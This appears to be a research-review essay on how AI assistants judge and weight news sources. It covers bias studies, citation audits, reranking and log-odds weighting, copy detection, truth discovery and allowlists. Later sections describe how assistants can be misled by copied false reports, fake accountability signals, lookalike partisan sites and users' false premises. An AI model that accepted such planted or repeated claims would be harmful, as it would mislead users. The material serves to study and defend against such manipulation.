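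The researchers confirmed that the source's name was partly responsible by swapping the sources shown on two equally suitable results. In every task, each model chose the same text more often when it was shown with the favoured source. The difference was 19 to 65 points for shopping and 9 to 21 for academic papers, but sometimes close to zero for hotels. Newer models also had these preferences, and within the Qwen and Llama families, theirs were stronger than those of older models.

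#### How a preference can arise

Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of shopping sites and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. For some models, one site supplied the better product in 80% of the training examples. These models then chose that site 70 to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. Models trained with an even split chose each site close to 50% of the time.

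This is a reasonable inference if the site really does have better products, but the model wrongly continues to rely on the name when the available information shows that the two products are equally good. An assistant could learn to favour well-edited newspapers in the same way if human raters preferred answers drawn from them during training. It would have learned to associate good answers with certain names rather than with corrections or editors. That association would not lead it to extend the preference to an unfamiliar weekly with equally strict editors, or to withdraw it from a famous newspaper that had dismissed its editors.

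The models relied more on names when information was missing. When a request specified a price but neither result gave one, some models justified choosing a favoured site by saying that it usually had low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both results reduced the favoured site's advantage in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points.

Telling the model that the web address had nothing to do with the price changed the results by about one point. Telling it that the avoided site was usually cheap reduced the favoured site's share by 7 to 23 points. As in Khan and colleagues' study, giving the model a new reason worked better than asking it to ignore an old one. The second instruction worked whether or not the site was cheap, so it is also an easy way to mislead the model.

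### What models say about news sites

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked models to score the credibility of news sites from 0 to 1. The study first appeared in 2023, but its current version covers nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers gave each model only a site's web address and allowed it to leave unfamiliar sites unrated. They compared the scores for 7,523 sites with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues assembled.

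On the sites that every model rated, the models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models learned similar descriptions of the sites from similar training text. Averaging several models' answers would therefore add little. If these figures behave like ordinary correlations, the average of all nine models' scores would correlate with the experts' ratings at about 0.55.

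The models were less likely to rate obscure sites. Larger models gave no rating to many of them, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. But among the sites that a model did rate, its agreement with the experts had no clear relationship with popularity.

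In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. The models, released between May 2024 and April 2025, included DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable, but less often on the sites it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of those reliable sites as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

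Those errors would matter more in practice than in the study, where nearly half the sites were unreliable. Suppose 90% of the sites an assistant finds are reliable, and it rejects 32% of the reliable sites and 95% of the unreliable ones. Out of 1,000 sites, it would reject 288 reliable ones and 95 unreliable ones, so three-quarters of the rejected sites would be reliable.

Giving a model the site's homepage often made little difference. Loru and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant sites a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct (1 is perfect). Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. These models must have based most of their judgements on what they already knew about a site or guessed from its name. A site that recently introduced or abandoned a corrections policy would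 probably keep its old rating until a developer retrained the model.

#### Political skew

Both studies found that models judged right-leaning sites more harshly than the experts did. Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's and compared the differences for 2,683 sites with left-leaning or right-leaning audiences. With no political role in the prompt, seven of the nine models significantly favoured the left-leaning sites. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed the skew, and telling it to answer as an Independent reduced or removed it. In Loru and colleagues' study, when NewsGuard rated a site reliable, models were more likely to call it unreliable if it leaned right.

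Comparing models with experts allows for the possibility that right-leaning sites in the sample really are less reliable on average, but not for bias in the experts' ratings. If the experts were too harsh on right-leaning sites, the models' true skew would be larger than these studies suggest, and if they were too lenient, it would be smaller.

Loru and colleagues think the skew comes from associations in the training text rather than a political stance. Extreme rhetoric and false claims often appear together, so a model may rate legitimate conservative journalism as unreliable because it uses some of the same words. Names such as "Trump" and "Biden" were among the terms that models listed as reasons for calling a site unreliable. An accountability test would at least avoid this mistake, since it ignores a site's political vocabulary.

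#### The criteria models choose

One of Loru and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing accountability. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 human participants to choose and rank five of six criteria for judging a news site: factual accuracy, ownership transparency, author accountability, manipulative language, diversity of perspectives and professional writing. Both groups put factual accuracy first, but the model consistently placed ownership transparency in its top three, while the people rarely chose it and often ranked it last.

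The model's choice resembles a rating body's more than an ordinary reader's, but none of the six criteria was about corrections or complaints. The ranking is also a statement about sources, and Khan and colleagues showed that such statements do not reliably predict behaviour. When Gemini followed the procedure on 27 Italian sites, it identified all the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable but struggled with the reliable ones, so it could misjudge a site even after choosing a sensible criterion.

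### What deployed assistants cite

The sources an assistant cites depend on its model, its search system and which websites allow it access. These factors can make a large difference, as a study by Suzgun and colleagues shows, using questions drawn from same-day BBC articles. The assistants, as of February 2026, ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none.

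This is weak evidence about how the models assess the BBC, because the broadcaster tells AI companies' software not to collect its pages and has threatened legal action against companies that do so anyway. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's higher rate may reflect a more permissive approach to collecting pages. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which the BBC never appeared in ChatGPT's answers about UK news.

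The BBC has editors, publishes corrections and answers to an outside regulator, so it would do well under most forms of accountability weighting. But weighting has no effect on a source that the assistant is not allowed to read. Publishers with legal departments may be more likely to enforce such restrictions. If so, the pages available to an assistant would come from less accountable publishers, on average, than those on the web as a whole.

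GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions correctly and Claude 90%, mostly by finding the same facts in sources other than the BBC. These scores are for multiple-choice questions. On a day when the researchers also asked for free responses, accuracy on those was 16 to 17 points lower on average. Even when a secondary report contains the right answer, the user sees the name of an outlet that repeated the story instead of the one that checked it and would have to correct any errors.

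English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall, even though five of the six BBC services in the study publish in other languages. Wikipedia's accountability is hard to judge. Most of its editors use pseudonyms, and no editor-in-chief takes responsibility for an article, but anyone can challenge a claim, and a public history records every change. A developer who looked only for named authors and a corrections page would give Wikipedia a low weight.

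Language could matter more than editorial standards. The assistants' accuracy was 79% for questions in Hindi and 89 to 91% for the other five services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the assistants used the figure of 10 to 12% from English-language sources. Those sources may have counted different groups, so they were not necessarily wrong. But the search results had effectively determined which figure the assistants used before the model could compare the sources.

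The assistants also cited different sources. Claude often used the Indian outlet Aaj Tak for Hindi questions and Zerkalo for Russian ones, while GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic. People who asked different assistants the same question could therefore get answers drawn from publishers with quite different arrangements for handling errors. Assistants that cited sources more often were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited the least often and ranked third.

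Users are sources too, and assistants may trust them more than they should. Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in some questions, as a user who had misremembered a story might. The assistants' accuracy then fell to between 19 and 70%, and the most easily misled assistant accepted the false premise 64% of the time. If the parent asked why eleven schools had lead in their water, an assistant might adopt the anonymous website's figure without retrieving the page.

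Yang and Menczer note that leaked instructions for popular assistants, which the companies have not confirmed, tell them to consider the quality and credibility of sources. If these are genuine, some developers already want a form of source weighting. But the instructions do not define credibility, so in practice the model's existing preferences would determine which sources it treats as credible.

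### Accountability or fame?

There is fairly direct evidence that AI systems favour popular and official sources. Schuster and colleagues changed only the circulation of an invented newspaper, and models favoured it more when its circulation was higher. The models also preferred a government agency to a newspaper, although the prompt contained no information about whether the agency had to answer to a court, a parliament or anyone else.

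Familiarity affects which sources a model favours mostly by determining which ones it can recognize. Counts of training documents suggest that a source's reputation matters more than how often people mention it. Reputation may partly reflect accountability, because newspapers that hide their errors attract criticism. But it also reflects age, wealth, politics and language, and none of these studies separates these factors.

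A better experiment would give invented newspapers different accountability mechanisms while holding everything else constant. Each model would read two conflicting tables, as in Schuster and colleagues' study, with a short description of each newspaper. The most useful comparisons would be:

| Newspaper A | Newspaper B | What a preference for A would show |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors, sells 5,000 copies | Does not correct errors, sells 5,000 copies | Accountability matters |
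| Corrects errors, sells 500,000 copies | Corrects errors, sells 5,000 copies | Popularity matters |
| Corrects errors, sells 5,000 copies | Does not correct errors, sells 500,000 copies | Accountability outweighs this difference in popularity |

A model might favour a newspaper just because its description sounds respectable. The researchers should therefore include a pair in which one newspaper "publishes corrections and belongs to a press council" and the other "publishes recipes and belongs to a business association". They should repeat the test with government agencies, some of which answer to an independent auditor and some of which don't. With enough combinations, they could estimate

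source preference = *a* × accountability + *b* × popularity + *c* × official status

where each term is the difference between the two sources. If *a* were close to zero while *b* and *c* were large, the model would be responding to fame and rank. Schuster and colleagues' 7,440 pairs of tables would provide plenty of material, and the test would cost little to run on current models.

Tests with invented newspapers can show only whether a model uses information about accountability when someone provides it. To find out whether models already use such information from their training, researchers would need pairs of real newspapers with similar circulations, ages and political leanings, only one of which passes NewsGuard's criterion on corrections. They could attribute the same article to each newspaper, as Khan and colleagues did, and see which version the model chose.

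A useful test would also vary the claim. Defamation law covers an accusation against a contractor but not a figure for the effects of lead. A model that gave both claims the same boost for coming from an accountable source would be treating accountability as one more sign of prestige.

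## How could an assistant use accountability in its answers?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a model's existing preferences can add information about accountability at several points, from a label beside each citation (the weakest option) to an allowlist (the strongest).

### Labels beside citations

Labeling cited sources requires only a table of ratings and the addresses of the cited pages. NewsGuard (2026) upgraded its browser extension in May to work inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Subscribers, who pay $4.95 a month, see a trust score next to each cited source. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, on Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension shows the agency's score of 15 out of 100.

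The label is added after the model writes the answer, so it can warn the reader about a bad source but can't remove that source's influence. It also can't cover pages the assistant read but didn't cite. NewsGuard's total score doesn't show whether anyone is accountable for errors. A developer could have the assistant put more useful information in the answer itself, such as "the local paper, which publishes corrections, reports two schools".

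No independent test of the chatbot version appears to exist. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports an earlier experiment with NewsGuard's extension in ordinary browsing, where the labels had little effect on average on the quality of the news people read. Labels inside an answer might work better, because the reader sees them while deciding what to believe, but that would need testing.

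### A boost in the search ranking

A system can rerank pages by multiplying each page's similarity to the query by a prior for its source, and the model then receives only the first few. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies the prior after an ordinary similarity search has chosen the candidates, so it cannot recover a trustworthy page that the search missed.

A prior can also be much stronger than it looks. Suppose the candidate pages have similarity scores from 0.7 to 0.9, and newspapers have a prior of 0.9 against 0.5 for anonymous sites. The best anonymous page scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the worst newspaper page scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so every newspaper page outranks every anonymous one. If the model reads only the top ten, the prior works like an allowlist. Raising the prior to a small power, such as 0.2, weakens its effect. The anonymous page then scores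 0.78 and the newspaper page 0.69, so the more relevant page ranks higher.

Relevance matters even when the reliability scores are good. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini access to 1,000 simulated sources. The model answered 69% of questions correctly when it consulted the four most reliable sources, and 77% when it consulted the four most reliable of those with relevant information.

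Microsoft's Bing and the Czech search and web portal company Seznam.cz both use the Journalism Trust Initiative's certificates. Because the certificates cover only process, using them is closer to accountability weighting than using anything based on NewsGuard's total score. But so few outlets have been audited that a system that treated a missing certificate as a bad sign would demote most of the world's careful newspapers. No independent test appears to have compared either company's results with and without the certificates.

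### Weighing conflicting reports

Once the model has the pages, it may have to decide between them. Suppose the claim is that a town's water exceeds the legal limit for lead, which is either true or false, and that a source of reliability *r* gets such claims right with probability *r*. By Bayes' rule, its report multiplies the odds in favor of what it says by *r*/(1 − *r*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source contributes

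weight = log(*r*/(1 − *r*))

to its own side, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right. (This assumes that the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. Otherwise, the assistant adds the logarithm of the prior odds.) The rule is the two-valued case of a formula that Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, use for sources that make their errors independently.

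With natural logarithms, a source with a reliability of 0.9 counts 2.20, and one with a reliability of 0.6 counts 0.41. If the strong source says the water is safe and several weak ones say it isn't, the result depends on how many weak ones there are and whether they are independent:

| Sources against the strong one | Their total | Probability that the strong one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources at 0.6 | 2.03 | 54% |
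| Six independent sources at 0.6 | 2.43 | 44% |
| Six copies of one report at 0.6 | 0.41 | 86% |

A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong counts against whatever it says. Weights grow quickly near the top of the scale. A reliability of 0.99 gives a weight of 4.60, as much as eleven weak sources combined, while 0.95 gives only 2.94. Overrating a famous newspaper by four percentage points can therefore change the answer more than misjudging several blogs. Developers also have to check claims to convert ratings into reliabilities, because a rating of 95 out of 100 does not mean a 95% chance of being right.

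The calculation changes when a question has many possible answers. In the model that Dong and colleagues use, a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of *n* wrong values, so its weight is log(*nr*/(1 − *r*)). If there are ten possible wrong answers for the number of schools, the strong source has a weight of 4.50 and each weak one 2.71, so two weak sources that agree outweigh the strong one. Their agreement counts for more because independent sources rarely give the same wrong answer. But if one copied the other, their agreement adds no evidence, so an assistant that overlooks copying makes a larger mistake with numbers than with yes-or-no claims.

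Sometimes an assistant's best answer is to report both sides. If two sources' answers come out at 54% to 46%, confidently reporting the stronger source's answer would mislead the user. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) converts unresolved disagreement between documents into a measure of uncertainty, which an assistant could use to decide when to report both.

### Six sources or one?

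In the table, learning that the six reports were copies moved the strong source from 44% to 86%, while raising its reliability from 0.9 to 0.95 would have moved it only to 63%. Copies are also common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. That is a lower bound, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing from it.

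Their detector breaks the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and links two articles if they share at least about 60% of their combined sequences. Of 150 linked pairs, 52 were stories from the same news agency, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and eight reproduced a press release. One was an aggregator's copy, and the other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. An assistant can therefore also use ownership disclosures to identify outlets that might be repeating one another.

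Models already tend to favour repeated text. In the same study, Metales and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of them after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to identical copies, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. When a note identified the reports as reprints of a single story, it accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected true claims that carried the note. It apparently treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

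Removing the copies before the model reads them works better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model one report from each group of copies. Phi4 then accepted 9% of the false claims, down from 57% to 67%, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share of true claims accepted fell by 10 points.

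The five-word method linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. To detect reworded copies, Metales and colleagues measure what share of the later article's names, numbers, dates and quotations is missing from the earlier one. An independent reporter usually adds new details, such as another witness. Treating articles with less than 40% new items as copies caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a language model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details.

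An assistant that simply counts groups also needs a nearly perfect copy detector. If the detector misses 8% of copies and a story has ten of them, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and the assistant counts each missed copy as a new source.

The answers that sources give can also reveal copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava observed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. In their formula, each correct answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and each shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 40. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third.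 Majority voting gets three employers wrong. Ignoring the copiers gets four right, and also giving more weight to the more accurate sources gets all five right.

This method depends on knowing which answers are wrong, which is hard if the copiers are the majority. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found this problem in a study of 13 AI agents built on five underlying models. When related agents dominate the vote, their shared errors look like the truth, so the method fails to identify them as related. Grouping the agents by underlying model, or by how often they agree, doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong. Each member of a group of *k* then gets 1/*k* of a vote. For news, the equivalent would be to group outlets by owner and news agency before looking at their claims.

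In Berti-Equille's tests, discounting a group improved accuracy when the largest group was weaker than the other agents, but reduced accuracy when the largest group was the strongest. An assistant that finds 30 reprints of an Associated Press story should therefore count them as one source and give it the Associated Press's reliability, not that of the average website reprinting the story.

### Estimating reliability from data

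The weights so far require knowing each source's reliability. Truth discovery methods estimate it from the claims themselves, without consulting any institution. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes an early example, TruthFinder (2008). TruthFinder gives every source a starting level of trust, computes a confidence score for each claim from the sources that make it, resets each source's trust to the average confidence in its claims, and repeats until the numbers settle.

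TruthFinder gives a source with trust *t* a weight of −log(1 − *t*), based on the chance that every source making a claim is wrong. A source with trust 0.9 gets a weight of 2.30 and one with trust 0.6 gets 0.92, so three of the weaker sources outvote the stronger one. Under the log-odds rule, it would take six. A source that is right half the time still adds 0.69. The method therefore gives too much weight to the number of sources, and it performed less well when there were many conflicting values. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found high inconsistency and many poor sources even in two subjects that its authors expected to be fairly clean.

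Dong and colleagues at Google applied the idea to much of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from over two billion pages. Their model starts with each source's accuracy set at 80%, then alternates between estimating which facts are true and how accurate each source is. It also estimates how often the extraction programs misread a page, so that their mistakes don't lower a website's score. The model produced trust scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

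These scores had almost no relationship with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, based on the links to it. The researchers examined 100 websites with high trust scores and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. This is good evidence that popularity is not a reliable sign of accuracy, and that software can find accurate sites that few people link to.

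The method works best on facts that appear on many sites and seldom change. Some sites scored high for trivial facts, such as a film site that repeatedly stated that Hindi films are in Hindi. Sites that copied others were also a problem, because the researchers could not yet detect copying across billions of pages. A site's record on nationalities is also weak evidence that it will be right about last night's council meeting.

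Links offer another way to estimate reliability, which *Source-Aware Reranking* could use as its prior. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* built a network of about 17,000 English-language news sites from the links in 103 million articles. Known reliable sites start at +1, known unreliable ones at −1 and the rest at 0. In one of the better versions, the program repeatedly updates

score = starting value + *γ* × sum of (linking site's score × share of its links that point here)

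where *γ* is a number below 1 that reduces the influence of distant sites. Take an unrated weekly and set *γ* to 0.4. A reliable newspaper that sends it 10% of its links adds 0.04, but an unreliable site that sends it 30% subtracts 0.12. The weekly ends up at −0.08 and counts as unreliable, although it may have done nothing except report a story that the second site liked.

On 85 sites, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's when the program had information about which of those sites were reliable. Without that information, the correlation was 0.67, which is a fairer estimate of how the method would do on unfamiliar sites. PageRank's correlation was 0.54. The method gives no score to new sites that no other site links to.

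Berti-Equille's study suggests that checking a few answers directly can replace much of this inference. Without an answer key, the method that gave related agents one vote between them was right 71.6% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 62.4% for majority voting. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, the gap was smaller, at 70.7% to 67.4%. But when Berti-Equille used an answer key for 20 questions to choose the best single agent, that agent beat every method of combining answers on three of the four benchmarks. News sources are less similar to one another than these agents, and no single outlet covers everything. Still, a developer who can fact-check 20 claims from each major source should probably do so before building anything elaborate.

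### Giving the model credibility scores

Retrieval systems that use these estimates have either combined the sources' answers by vote or told the model how credible each document is.

The system that Hwang and colleagues built does the first. It queries every source with the same questions, estimates reliability by the truth-discovery loop, then takes a weighted vote. In one example, two sources with true reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.29 date the return of a television series to November 2018, while a third, with a true reliability of 0.86, dates it to November 2017, so the weighted vote correctly picks 2017. The estimates were also close for real people. The system estimated that 17.5% of one politician's statements were true, compared with 16.5% based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. But those statements were already widely discussed, so the search results may have included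 fact checks of them.

In a successor, *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) check documents for agreement before considering their reliability. The model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model marks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The researchers prove that, if attackers control at most a fifth of the documents and the second model seldom errs, the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows.

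In the lead case, with one page on each side, the ranking would break the tie in the newspaper's favor. If three copies of the anonymous page turned up, they would win, because the method prefers the larger set and uses the ranking only to break ties. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where copies of one false report make up most of the results. Shen and colleagues also propose a version for larger collections that samples documents in proportion to a reliability score, which gives a trusted source more influence than a tie-break does.

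Other systems tell the model how credible each document is. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) labeled each document's credibility as high, medium or low and tested models on news questions where at least half the articles were fake. Mistral 7B, a small model of the time, answered 20% correctly without labels and 32% with them. After training on examples that explained how to use the labels, it answered 61% correctly. The researchers knew which articles were fake when they wrote the labels, so real ratings, which are sometimes wrong, would help less.

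*CrAM* (2024) changes the model's attention, the internal mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the answer, instead of writing a label. *CrEst* (2025) supports both approaches and estimates credibility without human ratings. Changing attention requires access to the model's inner workings. Only the company that runs a closed model has that access, so outside developers have to use written labels.

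A written description can convey more information than a score. *MEDIAREF* (2026) provides background checks that briefly summarize such things as a news outlet's ownership, editorial practices, factual record and political orientation. These summaries come closest of all these inputs to describing accountability, and a model could use them to decide which mechanisms cover the claim in question.

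There is little recent evidence on how much information about sources helps. In a preliminary experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before gpt-oss-20b rewrote its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. Models may already answer many of those questions correctly without source information, so local news would be a better test.

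### Allowlists

An allowlist uses the same ratings as a label, but to admit or exclude each site. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between a curated collection, which lets a service trust its sources but can't cover every question, and open search, which covers almost anything at uneven quality. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports this need even for models that could reason and search the web. Fact-checking suits curation because someone has often checked the claim before. A curated collection is less likely to answer a parent's question about one town's schools.

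The main public example is NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that costs $6 a month and gives half its revenue to the publishers it cites. It has a list of 12,000 approved sources, and NewsGuard says it also has 41 editorial safeguards and checks answers against a catalogue of 64,000 false claims. Stelter reports in CNN's *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* that the chatbot doesn't read behind paywalls, and that only two of the outlets NewsGuard had informed before the launch asked to opt out. If the local paper in the lead case charges for its articles, the chatbot might have neither that paper's report nor the anonymous one.

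No independent test of NewsGuard AI appears to exist, and CNN saw a demonstration that the company ran. NewsGuard's own audits found that leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics 29% of the time according to its May announcement, or 35% according to its June one. The launch announcement gives no comparable figure for NewsGuard AI. Even a good result wouldn't show that the allowlist was responsible, since the catalogue of false claims might account for most of the result on a test made of known false claims. A tester would need to run the chatbot with and without each part, and count the questions it can't answer as well as the ones it gets wrong.

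### Different weights for different questions

A single weight per source is too crude for any of these designs. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a source's reliability can differ significantly between subjects, and some truth-discovery methods estimate it separately for each subject. Each estimate then rests on fewer checked claims, so accountability mechanisms become more useful as evidence.

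The origin of a report's information also matters. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a judge that groups an assistant's cited sources by "evidence root" and passes the answer only if there are at least two roots. Reposts and paraphrases share a root with their original, but an analysis that adds its own verification counts as a new root.

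**Breaking news.** In the first hour, most reports may come from one source, such as a police statement, and editors have had little time to check it. To use invented figures, an outlet that is right 95% of the time on finished stories might be right 80% of the time at this stage, which would cut its weight from 2.94 to 1.39. Cross-checking is also less reliable. Hwang and colleagues' system judged claims from two politicians correctly 93 to 95% of the time, but its accuracy was only 80% for an account posting breaking news, because few other sources had covered the same events. Older reports should also count for less. Pan and colleagues lower a document's relevance level as it ages, then label it with the lower of that level and the source's reliability, so a good newspaper's outdated story gets a low label. For a developing story, an assistant should favour the newest version from an accountable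 outlet and say when it was published.

Ten news articles about one scientific study all rely on the same source, so the assistant should read the study itself. The relevant accountability mechanisms are the journal's peer review and its record of corrections and retractions. Hwang and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to specialized topics because there are too few references to compare. A capable model can partly make up for that by assessing the methods and data itself.

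**A company's own statements.** A company is the best source for what it announced, charges or recalled, but a poor one for whether its product works. Capturing this difference requires a more general form of the log-odds rule. A report's weight is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the source would make the report if it were true over the probability that it would make it if it were false. Suppose a filter manufacturer has a 0.95 probability of saying its filters remove lead if they do, and a 0.8 probability if they don't. The statement has a weight of only 0.17. If the company has a 0.2 probability of admitting a failure when there was one, and a 0.01 probability when there wasn't, the admission has a weight of 3.0, more than a report from the source with a reliability of 0.9. Newspapers that reprint either statement without checking it add no weight.

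An eyewitness posting from a phone usually has no editor or corrections page, so a system that scored only institutions would give the account no weight. It is more useful to check whether the person was there and whether anyone else saw the same thing. Separate first-hand accounts of an event count as independent because they can be checked against each other, but two newspaper stories quoting the same witness do not. A newspaper does add some evidence if its editor confirmed that the witness was present. If a newspaper reports two affected schools and a teacher posts a photograph of a shut-off notice on a drinking fountain at a third, the assistant should mention the photograph alongside the newspaper's figure and say that nobody has confirmed it yet.

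## Would accountability weighting make assistants easier to manipulate?

Accountability weighting would make it harder to mislead an assistant by flooding the web with false pages. But manipulators could learn which signals to imitate, and trusted outlets would become more valuable to capture. Under the log-odds rule, a thousand sites that are right half the time on yes-or-no claims don't change the assistant's estimate. If the assistant mistakenly assigns one of them the 0.9 reliability of a good newspaper, that site's weight rises from 0 to 2.20, so a manipulator would gain more from building one convincing newspaper than a thousand anonymous pages.

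A signal can also lose its value once assistants reward it. As an invented example, suppose 80% of honest sites and 20% of dishonest ones have a corrections page. Finding a corrections page then multiplies the odds that a site is honest by four. If dishonest sites add corrections pages to gain weight with assistants, until 80% of them have one, finding one no longer changes the odds.

Capture, in which someone takes control of a trusted source, is a slower problem. Someone who buys a struggling local newspaper today gets its readers and its place in search results. Under accountability weighting, the buyer would also get unusual influence over what assistants tell people about the town, at least until a rating body noticed the change.

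### Which signals are hard to fake?

A signal helps against manipulation only if it is harder for dishonest publishers to produce than for honest ones. No study appears to have measured how hard each signal is to fake, so the order below is a judgement based on what faking each one would require.

| Signal | What a dishonest publisher would need | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections page or statement of standards | Text on its own website | Almost nothing |
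| Named editors and reporters | Invented people with plausible histories | Low |
| Owner who appears in a company register | A false official record, which may be a crime | Moderate |
| Long publishing history | Years of articles, or an older site to buy | Moderate to high |
| Certificate from an outside audit | Evidence that satisfies an inspector | High |
| Press council rulings | Real complaints and an independent panel | Very high |
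| Court judgments | Real opponents and a judge | Highest |

Imitators already use signs of accountability that are easy to fake. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes the California Courier, which declares on its Facebook page that "Our mission is transparency" but has no information on its website about who owns it. The self-declarations that publishers can make under European media law are about as easy to write. Some operators also want official recognition. Editor & Publisher's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* reports that the people behind a quasi-local news site that promoted Democratic candidates sought the news media's exemption from campaign finance rules.

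A high price won't deter everyone. In an earlier US election cycle, CJR found that a conservative network of local-news sites had received at least $1.6 million from three political action committees. A network with that income could easily pay for an audit. A rule requiring it to name its backers truthfully would be harder to meet, because a lookalike site depends on hiding them.

The signals that are hard to fake have a different weakness, which is that few honest publishers have them either. An empty court record is also easy to get, because a site that nobody has sued may be careful, obscure or impossible to find. An assistant should therefore give credit only when a publisher has been held to account.

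Weighting sources by process criteria alone would be easier to game than weighting them by NewsGuard's total score. A site that faked all five process criteria and failed everything else would earn 37.5 of NewsGuard's 100 points, well below the pass mark, but would score 100% on a scale made up only of those five criteria. A developer who separates accountability from content therefore needs someone to verify that a site's accountability mechanisms are real.

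### Lookalike sites in election answers

In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico Magazine of chatbots' answers to questions about the US midterm elections. They based the questions on recent coverage by 12 partisan sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that pose as independent local news outlets. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), seven chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers. ChatGPT had the highest rate (70.8%) and Grok the lowest (29.2%). Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that the source was partisan.

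The analysts chose topics that the lookalike sites had covered, so these figures don't mean that half of all election answers draw on such sites. The audit also counted citations rather than false statements. In 7.7% of answers, a lookalike site was the only source cited in the text, but the list at the end included other sources, so better pages may have been available for some of those answers.

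The chatbots cited left-leaning lookalikes three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts thought this might have more to do with how often the left-leaning sites published than with political bias in the chatbots. If they are right, sites can already gain influence by publishing more, and accountability weighting would reduce that advantage.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells source ratings and that Politico did not replicate the audit.

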